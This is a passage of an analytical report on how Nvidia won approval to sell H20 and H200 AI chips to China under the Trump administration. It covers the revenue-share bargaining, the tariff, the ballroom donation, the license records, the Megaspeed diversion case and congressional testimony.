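There are reasons to be cautious about these remarks, however. Huang made them while he was seeking Chinese orders and facing criticism from American senators, so taking credit for the decision would not have helped him. He also told the same journalists that companies could "influence" governments, which goes beyond informing them. When the president later wanted a share of the H200 sales, Huang haggled over the price.

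### The 15 percent

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China, according to news reports at the time. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, quotes an early objection from Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China: "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." The 50 percent demand that Huang described under oath concerned the later H200.

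Teter described the H20 arrangement differently on December 2, 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026) confirms that he was under oath. He described an "intent or expectation" by the administration that Nvidia would pay, rather than an agreement. He had told officials that Nvidia would not pay, because no statute or regulation provided for the payment. He believed that both export law and the Constitution prohibited it. Asked whether any money had changed hands, he answered, "we didn't pay any 15 percent" (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, 2026).

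Teter also said that Trump arrived at such figures by "casting around" and asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent. It isn't clear which chip Trump had in mind, since the fee was 15 percent for the H20 and later 25 percent for the H200.

Teter's testimony and the reports of a deal could both be accurate. Huang may have accepted the 15 percent in principle when he spoke to Trump, and Nvidia's lawyers may then have refused to pay without a legal instrument requiring it. If so, the president and the chief executive agreed on a price before anyone had worked out whether the government could lawfully charge it. Teter spoke only for Nvidia, so his testimony doesn't establish what AMD paid.

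At the $4.6 billion in H20 sales Nvidia made in its last quarter before the restriction took hold, 15 percent would have been about $690 million a quarter. But sales did not return to anywhere near that $4.6 billion. China had raised concerns that the H20 might contain security risks, and Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" for remote access or control. Teter told the investigators that what Nvidia shipped under the new arrangement "wasn't very much".

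## How was the sale of the H200 to China approved?

By the autumn of 2025 Nvidia had permission to sell the H20 in China, but it was shipping very few. Jensen Huang wanted to sell a better chip there, and he asked to sell Blackwell, the family of chips American customers were buying at the time.

### The Blackwell refusal

Trump was to meet Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and access to Blackwell would have been a large concession to offer him. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials reportedly opposed the sale, and Trump met Xi without approving it. On October 31 Huang was still saying that the decision was up to Trump, according to a timeline in Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026).

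Huang did not get everything he asked for. He had much the same access to Trump in October as in December, when he won approval for the H200. The difference seems to be that in October, officials with their own access to Trump objected before he had promised anything. If the reports are right, they didn't need the licensing committees to do so. Rubio, whose department can object to any license application, took his case directly to the president, as Huang had.

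Nvidia still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China. When House investigators asked Huang in December 2026 about a future sale on the same financial terms as the H200, he said the company would "of course comply".

### The announcement

The H200 came out in 2023 and is a generation behind Blackwell. On November 21, 2025, after Trump and Xi had agreed to a trade truce, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering H200 sales to China. According to a person familiar with the talks, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), the options ranged from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything and overwhelming Huawei. The H200 was a compromise between the two. Some White House officials still had security concerns about it, according to The National (2025).

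Huang met Trump on December 3. He told reporters that they had discussed export controls but gave no specifics. He then went to the Capitol for a closed meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the controls. In Brown (2025), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, Huang argues that China won't accept chips that Nvidia has deliberately weakened, so the United States should offer "the most competitive chips we can". The H20 was one of those weakened chips, so this was an argument for replacing it.

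The senators disagreed about how much weight to give Huang's views. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called the meeting "a very healthy discussion". John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away because he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China. The National reported that Huang also wanted the committee to drop a provision in a pending bill that would have made such sales harder. The committee's Democrats had no part in the meeting, and Elizabeth Warren said Huang should answer questions in public, which he did before the same committee exactly a year later.

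On December 8, five days after the meeting, Trump announced on his social media platform, Truth Social, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. He had already told Xi about the decision.

A case ordinarily reaches the president last, if at all. With the H200, Trump decided first, then told Xi and then the public, and BIS changed its policy about five weeks later. ECRA allows this, but by January an official who wanted to keep the old policy would have been asking Trump to break his word to Xi.

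According to Bloomberg's source, Trump approved the sale because he had concluded that the H200 carried a lower security risk, as Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Huang and David Sacks, who was inside the White House, had both been making a similar argument for months, so the reasoning alone doesn't show whom Trump was listening to. The idea did not start in the December 3 meeting, because the administration was considering H200 sales at least 12 days earlier. Huang may have strengthened the case or settled doubts about it.

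Huang knew a great deal about the market for AI chips and, by his own account, little about the security risks. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) quotes him testifying that nobody had given him a defense briefing and that he had no knowledge of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Any security advice the president received would have had to come from someone else.

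Later in December, Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded a briefing before BIS approved any sales. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they wanted an assessment of the chips' military potential and of how American allies had reacted. They also asked for the text of any agreement and an assessment of the most advanced chips China could make itself. Under the ordinary procedure, officials would have considered most of these questions before the announcement.

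### Bargaining over the price

Huang described the bargaining under oath on December 1, 2026. Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds. Huang thought this was too high and suggested 15 percent. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," he told the investigators, as Cameron reported.

On $10 billion of sales, Trump's opening demand of 50 percent would have cost Nvidia $5 billion, Huang's offer of 15 percent $1.5 billion, and the final 25 percent $2.5 billion. Huang may have halved the government's share by talking to the president, though Trump may never have expected to get 50 percent. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, also described Trump trying out different fees. All of this comes from Nvidia's side. Huang recalled the three percentages in an interview where he said he could not remember much else. He had little reason to invent them, since the story exposes him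 to the charge of haggling over a national security decision.

Huang proposed paying 15 percent on the H200 even though Teter had refused on legal grounds to pay the same 15 percent on the H20. Huang may have expected the lawyers to find a lawful way to pay, or he and Trump may not have discussed the legal question.

Huang told the investigators that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us". He estimated the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year, twice his estimate of May 2025. The 25 percent also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds. That interest could grow, as Trump told the New York Post in December 2026 that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia.

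### The tariff and the January rule

The government could not charge Nvidia the 25 percent directly because ECRA bans license fees and the Constitution bans export taxes, as Teter had pointed out in the case of the H20. A tariff formally avoids both bans because the government charges it on imports.

In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and similar chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. Chips for American data centers were exempt. The tariff could raise money from sales to China only if the chips entered the United States first, and sellers had no commercial reason to bring them in, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The BIS rule of the same month gave them a reason, because it required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and kept a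 presumption of denial for applications to ship them to China directly from another country.

Chips sold legally therefore go from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and a laboratory tests them, and then to China. Testing also serves security, since it can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the license allows. But because the tariff exempts chips that stay in the country and applies to those going to China, it works much like an export tax. Trump also justified the tariff as protection against imports that endanger national security, while BIS was clearing the same chips for export to China, which is under an American arms embargo.

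The tariff and the rule also apply to AMD's comparable chips, so Huang's main American competitor is subject to the terms he negotiated.

BIS's conditions included a laboratory test, a cap on quantity and screening of the buyer's own customers. The seller also had to show that exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said of the change that controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security".

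The cap on quantity and the laboratory test are fairly easy to check, but the screening requirement depends much more on what the buyer reports. BIS had to decide how much proof was enough for each condition after the president had already announced that the sales would happen.

### The ballroom donation

In October 2025, while Huang was seeking permission to sell Blackwell, Nvidia committed $25 million toward the new White House ballroom, a $300 million project that Trump was funding with private donations. Huang testified in 2026 that "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" and described what other donors had given. Nvidia's board then chose the top tier. Huang said it "didn't occur to me to say that it ...".

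Accounts differ on who asked for the ballroom gift. Huang testified that it wasn't Trump. Meeks said after the interview that Trump had solicited the gift himself, but Novaknown found that the transcript does not support this. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, said that someone from the White House made the request, but not the president. NBC News, relying on one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a longtime Trump fundraiser who works outside the government. The White House's pledge form for the ballroom listed O'Rourke as its main contact, so both NBC and Huang could be right. In November 2026, a spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke replied "He can't be bought" when Democrats asked whether donors had received promises in return for their money.

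Nvidia gave the money through the Trust for the National Mall, a nonprofit, and asked for anonymity. But on October 28 Huang, its chief executive, told reporters in Washington that he was "incredibly proud and delighted to help contribute in a small way", according to Quartz. Two weeks later the White House published a list of 37 donors that did not include Nvidia. The public learned that Nvidia had donated, but not how much it gave or that the White House had asked for the donation.

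Huang confirmed the sum at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, and said the money was for the "United States ballroom," not Trump's (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

No source shows that Trump approved the H200 in exchange for the donation. Huang testified that there was "no relationship" between the two, and an Nvidia spokesperson said the company's support for the country was "independent of any business interests". The grounds for suspicion are that the White House requested the donation while Nvidia was waiting for a decision from the president, and that Trump approved the H200 about two months after the gift. Meeks said that Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

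The timing can also support Huang. Nvidia committed the money in October, but Trump did not approve the sale of Blackwell chips, which Nvidia wanted that month. A leaked spreadsheet reported by the Washington Post lists 67 donations worth $333 million, an average of about $5 million. Nvidia gave five times the average, but so did Apple, the Adelson family and the satellite television executive Charles Ergen, none of whom was trying to sell AI chips to China. A company may also give because it fears what will happen if it refuses. That pressure can work without anyone promising anything, so sworn denials of a deal don't rule it out.

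### Pressure on the licensing staff

The January rule left BIS to judge each sale on its merits. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had been pressing his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarized the report but did not independently verify it.

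Hurrying the staff is not very damning by itself, because the president had announced a policy, companies were waiting, and an agency head is supposed to see that the work gets done. The claim about objections is more serious. Under case-by-case review, another department's doubts about a particular buyer are much of what BIS has to weigh, so an instruction to approve regardless of them leaves BIS little to review.

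Such an instruction could still be lawful if the other departments kept their right to appeal. But an appeal over the H200 would have gone to a board led by Howard Lutnick and then to Trump, who had publicly approved the sales.

Nvidia was in touch with these officials far more often than Huang's handful of conversations a year would suggest. Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to sources in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). He also reportedly invoked the president's wishes when he pressed Nvidia's case. If he did, Huang's access to Trump helped the company even when Huang wasn't present. A licensing official who hears from the applicant's lawyer that the president wants a sale can't easily check whether that's true, and may be reluctant to ask.

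Teter testified that Nvidia had negotiated export conditions with federal officials. Gooding reported that the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, said his interview raised further questions about Nvidia helping Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for the H200. An American exporter normally deals with BIS on its customer's behalf, because the exporter is the applicant. The chairmen's concern makes more sense if Nvidia was helping to weaken the conditions, but their statement doesn't establish that it was.

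### What the licenses allowed

License applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Mast used a power that ECRA gives committee chairmen to publish the records for Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Mast called the release the most detailed disclosure in the act's history.

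The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. Nearly 580,000 of these were H200s and the rest were AMD chips. The largest buyers named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) are well-known Chinese technology companies. The table includes the chips their subsidiaries could buy, and the figures for other buyers and the totals come from subtraction.

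| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Social media | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | Games and messaging | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Short videos | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | – |
| Other buyers | – | About 308,000 | – |
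| Total | – | About 580,000 | About 300,000 |

The number 75,000 appears so often that it looks like a limit. If so, it applied to each buyer's purchases from a single supplier, because ByteDance and Tencent could each get 150,000 chips by buying from AMD through a wholly owned subsidiary.

The reviewers at BIS may have been careful, since they did not approve everything the companies wanted. But in about six months they approved nearly as many chips as the cap allowed, going by the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 890,000. The records stop in May 2026, so they don't show what happened to the other applications after that.

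Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. Both have rejected the label. The list does not prohibit exports to them, and BIS could lawfully approve the sales. But the administration was in effect telling its own military to avoid these companies while allowing them to buy tens of thousands of advanced AI chips. If the Defense Department objected during the review, that did not stop the approvals.

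The tables, dated May 11, 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". They don't show whether any of the chips shipped later, perhaps under amended licenses.

### What Beijing let its companies buy

Nvidia had American permission before it knew whether China wanted the chips. On the day Huang met Trump in December 2025, a reporter asked him whether Beijing would allow the purchases. "We don't know. We have no clue," he said, according to the Taipei Times (2025). At a trade show in early January, while Nvidia was still finishing the American licensing process, he described Chinese customers' demand as "very high", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H200 demand in China is 'very high'* (2026).

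The Chinese government was less eager for the H200 than the country's companies were. The Information published *China Tells Tech Companies to Halt Nvidia H200 Chip Orders* on about January 7. BIS opened the way for the sales a week later, but Nvidia still had not made any deliveries in the spring. When Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing at the last minute in May, Semafor reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s under the new policy. A former Taiwanese legislator suggested that Trump wanted Huang there as a bargaining chip.

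Beijing later let some H200s through, but sales remained tiny. Stanciuc reported that by November the chips were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back import approvals. On November 17 Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.

After Trump's decision, far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers than BIS had approved, and the Chinese government did more than any American agency to limit the number. Beijing can reverse its position faster than Washington can restore a policy of refusing the sales, particularly if Huawei remains short of memory and Chinese developers keep asking for Nvidia's chips.

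## What happened when officials tried to stop suspected chip diversion?

American investigators suspect that some Nvidia chips reached China without an export license, through companies in Southeast Asia. In 2026, several cabinet members wanted to put one of those companies, Megaspeed, on the Entity List. Trump reportedly approved action three times between May and November, but the Commerce Department did not list Megaspeed until November 23, after the case became a public scandal.

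### Megaspeed and the investigation

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that runs data centers and rents out compute. For a long time, it was one of Nvidia's bigger customers, as Stanciuc reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). American investigators have spent more than a year trying to find out whether it funneled advanced chips into China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

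A company in Singapore could ship chips to Chinese customers, which is illegal without a license, or keep the chips in Southeast Asia and rent them to those customers over the internet, which BIS did not generally restrict until November 2026. Finding Chinese customers on Megaspeed's servers would therefore not have proved a violation. Investigators had to establish where the chips were. They also had to establish who really owned Megaspeed, because BIS already required a license to supply any business with a Chinese parent.

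In mid-November 2026, Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement on the case to "address inaccurate information" (Department of Justice, 2026). According to the statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

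After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, resellers and owners of used chips could still supply it. An Entity List entry would have covered those suppliers too, and it would have made spare parts and updates harder to get for the chips Megaspeed already had. BIS added Megaspeed to the list 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling.

### Nvidia's contact with the investigators

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorized Nvidia to talk to them. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) gives a different account from a Commerce official, who said that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and that, when the investigators told him about it, he instructed them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

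Summaries of the Times report differ on why the case moved to the Justice Department. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, says the contact led Commerce to halt its investigation and pass it to Justice. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) says Justice requested the case. If so, the transfer looks less like an attempt to suppress the case, since prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But a criminal investigation doesn't stop anyone from selling to the suspect in the meantime, so it was no substitute for a listing.

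Teter confirmed the contact under oath on December 2, 2026. He said he had approached BIS after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang, to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He said he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged an Entity List entry. The Republican chairmen of the two House committees drew a harsher conclusion, saying in a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP that Nvidia had approached the government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about the Singapore investigation.

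A company's lawyer can reasonably call investigators who have asked for its records, but it is worrying that Nvidia may have passed those investigators a question from the head of a suspect company, apparently mentioning the investigators' boss by name. Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia learned anything nonpublic about the evidence, the targets or possible penalties.

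### The May memo and the three approvals

In May 2026 Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of being a Chinese agent. Megaspeed says she had left the company in August 2025. The Justice Department has not determined whether she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to 黃, and Beijing denies that she did.

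The memo is known from *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios report based on six high-level sources. At a later meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act against companies suspected of diverting chips. One source said Lutnick and Kessler "were refusing". Trump approved action in May and again in August, but nothing happened either time. An official told Axios that Lutnick had met privately with Trump to try to change his mind.

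The dispute came to a head on November 5, when Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in the White House Situation Room. Bessent reportedly asked why Commerce had resisted the controls, particularly on Megaspeed, and the others sided with him. Lutnick seemed to agree but muttered, "I need to check with the president." One of the others suggested doing so that day, and at about 5 p.m. they all went to the Oval Office.

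Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. "Let's get it done," Trump said. According to the sources, Lutnick offered outside the room to come back with some options, and his colleagues told him that the president had already decided.

Executives can also use personal access to the president to support tighter controls, as Musk did in this meeting. The president consulted him by telephone, outside the agency process, just as he talked to Huang. Musk runs an AI company that buys Nvidia's chips and competes with Chinese developers. He may not have changed the outcome, since everyone in the room except Lutnick already agreed with him.

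A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. No one else took Lutnick's side in the argument, so most of the people who could describe the meeting disagreed with him and had a reason to make him look bad. Some of the six sources had heard the discussions themselves, while others knew of them from briefings. The evidence for the private appeals to Trump is particularly thin, because he and Lutnick may have been the only people present.

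On-the-record statements support part of the account. Bessent said publicly on November 13 that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favored listing Megaspeed, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had pushed for the listing, named the same three departments.

### "Commerce has the pen"

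Bessent explained the delay by saying that "commerce has the pen". This is puzzling because a majority of the committee can add a company to the Entity List. The three departments he named had three of the five votes if Treasury took part, but without Treasury, State and Defense had only two of four. Even with a majority, they needed Commerce's cooperation, because Commerce chairs the committee and its bureau, BIS, publishes the list. The public accounts of the dispute don't mention a vote before November. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that Commerce would not usually disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter, and that it should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began.

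The committee didn't need proof of a crime to list the companies. The eventual rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Unless the government learned something important in November, it could probably have made the same finding much earlier. Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents visited in June 2025, so the government had little reason to delay the listing to avoid alerting it.

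Lutnick's reported fear of a trade war is a more plausible reason and is consistent with the rest of the administration's policy. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended that rule in November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027, and took effect on November 9, four days after the Oval Office meeting.

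Commerce also points to its enforcement record. According to 黃, the joint statement said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that fines for export violations had reached 18 times their level under President Joe Biden. Commerce can fairly cite these figures against the charge that it ignored smuggling in general, but they don't explain why it waited on Megaspeed.

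Trump may be the better explanation for the delay. He could have ordered Lutnick to act in May, or replaced him when nothing happened, and he did neither. If other officials won Trump over at each meeting and Lutnick then privately persuaded him to reconsider, Lutnick was not disobeying anyone. BIS changed its H200 policy about five weeks after Trump announced his decision, but in the Megaspeed case more than six months passed between his reported approval in May 2026 and the first published restriction. He had announced the H200 decision publicly, so people would have noticed a delay. He made the Megaspeed decisions privately, and until Axios reported them in November, letting them lapse had few public consequences.

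### The resignation and the November rule

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

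The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury, and Rubio was national security adviser as well as secretary of state, so two of Lutnick's opponents on November 5 oversaw the drafting. The rule is long and technical, so their staffs probably started drafting it well before that meeting. Morrison Foerster noted that exporters had generally anticipated some of its provisions.

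The table lists the main changes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). "Chinese companies" means companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule treats Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

| Situation | What the rule requires | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| A seller knows that chips are going to a data center that will rent significant compute to Chinese companies | A license, with case-by-case review | Commercial recommender systems |
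| A data center starts renting them such compute after it has received the chips | The owner or operator needs a license | Commercial recommender systems |
| A data center was already doing so before the rule | A license within 90 days, or it faces future export restrictions | Commercial recommender systems |
| A seller sends chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A license | American-owned customers, if the seller reports the transaction |
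| A foreign factory makes advanced chips for a designer in a restricted country | Fewer ways to overcome the presumption that the chip needs a license | – |

The rule closes the legal gap that made a case like Megaspeed's hard to judge. But BIS will conduct case-by-case reviews of applications to rent out compute, so the rule's effect depends on how Lutnick and Kessler use their discretion.

A recommender system chooses which videos or products to show a user. The exception for these systems is valuable to Chinese social media companies and online retailers, and BIS said they don't pose the same security threat. The exception may be hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a landlord can't easily see what a tenant is running.

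Commerce also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Lutnick can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and Rubio holds both jobs. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced.

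### The listing and the reinstatement

On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. License applications to supply them face a presumption of denial. BIS had to name each company separately because its rule on affiliates was still suspended. BIS did not say that any chips had been diverted or specify which chips might have been involved.

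One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. In the spring BIS had approved sales of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba itself, so the government was treating the parent as an acceptable buyer and its reported subsidiary as a diversion risk. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want companies to use his country as "a conduit" around American controls. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Singaporean and American investigations were continuing.

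On the same day, Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, said, "President Trump was totally involved," and added, "We have to protect our geniuses." No source shows that anyone coordinated the reinstatement with the listing.

Huang already needed favorable export decisions from Trump. After November 23, he also partly owed Trump his job, which would make it harder to refuse a White House request. Trump, meanwhile, had publicly backed an executive whose company might have to give evidence in the Trump Justice Department's smuggling cases.

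### What Huang said under oath

Eight days after his return, Huang described his contacts with the administration to House investigators. They have little to check his account against because he took the president's calls alone and routinely deleted messages. Mollman reported that Huang acknowledged changing the settings for some of the messages.

Jensen Huang denied that Alice Huang had ever urged him to oppose tighter controls or to press Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales to China. "Absolutely not, sir," he said. He also denied that Chinese officials had asked him to do either, or that he had told Alice Huang about his conversations with Trump. When asked whether she had ever been present while he communicated with the president, he answered, "Not that I recall, sir."

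According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jensen Huang said that Alice Huang could have had access to his devices while he was in China. He could not recall whether he had reported the relationship to the American government or whether he had an active security clearance. People with clearances must normally report close contacts with foreigners. He said he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not remember the details.

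The committee counted 138 times that Huang answered "I do not recall" and 122 that he answered "I don't know", together about one for every page of the transcript. Its Republican chairmen accused him of "willful blindness". The count alone doesn't show evasion, since a chief executive may not know the details of one customer and a careful witness avoids guessing. But Huang had previously denied that anyone was smuggling AI chips, and by the committee's account, he stopped repeating the denial under questioning and acknowledged evidence of smuggling.

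No one has produced evidence that Huang asked Trump or Lutnick to spare Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company almost a year before the May memo, so it had little direct revenue to protect. It had more to lose from wider controls on data centers in Southeast Asia, which buy its most advanced chips. If Huang's access to Trump and Lutnick affected the dispute, it may have done so earlier, by helping to convince them that restricting sales does more harm than good.

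### The situation in early December

Mollman reports that a Justice Department official said on November 30 that the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Three weeks earlier, Trump had said the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Huang. The official's statement doesn't cover Megaspeed, and the criminal investigation has not ended. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness in smuggling cases and is not the focus of those cases.

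A government stake in Nvidia, an idea Trump mentioned to the New York Post in December, would create a new conflict of interest. The 25 percent charge earns the government money only on H200-class chips bound for China. As a shareholder, the government would gain from nearly everything Nvidia sells, including sales to data centers in Singapore and Malaysia. Each time BIS listed a large Nvidia customer, it would slightly reduce the value of the government's shares. The idea has a precedent, since the government took about a tenth of the American chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

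Lutnick has so far faced more pressure from Congress than from the president. CBS News reported that he and a senior official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news". Representative Ro Khanna has called for his impeachment, and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at the Commerce Department. On December 7 a White House official said Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick.

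Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The committee first arranged a sworn, transcribed interview after its chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him to appear, according to *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later reports describe a public hearing. Scott can subpoena Lutnick if he doesn't come. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to oversee the Commerce Department's budget, has said he is prepared to withhold the department's funding. Meeks and Kamlager-Dove have asked Lutnick in writing whether he ever discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia.

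## Does the pattern reach beyond Nvidia and China?

Jensen Huang's dealings with Trump over China are unusually well documented because Congress questioned him about them under oath. The record is thinner elsewhere, but national leaders and company chiefs have also settled chip deals in person in the Gulf, Asia and Europe, in some cases before Trump returned to office. Governments also don't fully control which data centers get chips, because when chips are scarce, a buyer with an export license still needs a willing seller.

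### How Nvidia rations its chips

*What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia's supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027, slightly more than the company's revenue for a quarter. How Nvidia divides its chips among customers therefore affects which AI developers can grow. Antitrust law limits how far a dominant seller can favor some customers, but no agency approves Nvidia's choices in advance. Export controls determine who may receive a chip but rarely address who should get one first.

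Huang described the system in April 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nvidia first works with customers on forecasts, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. A customer then has to place a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out". It may serve a later customer first if the earlier one's data center isn't ready. Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and doesn't raise a price once it has quoted one.

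Suppose a startup orders 10,000 chips in March and a large cloud company orders the same number in April. The startup is ahead in the queue. If its building still has no electricity in the autumn, Nvidia can send the chips to the cloud company, which makes sense because they would otherwise sit unused. But Nvidia judges which data center is ready, and neither customer can see the whole queue to check.

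Nvidia can also help a customer join the queue. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, which rent out AI compute, would not be where they are without Nvidia's support. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and backed it with guarantees of up to $6.3 billion. Huang insisted that Nvidia doesn't pick winners and that when it invests in one developer of AI models, it invests in all of them. Still, by financing its customers, Nvidia can influence who gets chips without changing the order of the queue.

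It is hard to tell how much personal appeals to Huang matter. Larry Ellison of Oracle told investors in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for chips over dinner. Huang told Patel that the dinner took place but denied that they had begged. Ellison wanted investors to know how badly Oracle needed chips. Huang has an interest in appearing fair, because customers who suspect favoritism may order more than they need or turn to AMD (Fortune, 2024).

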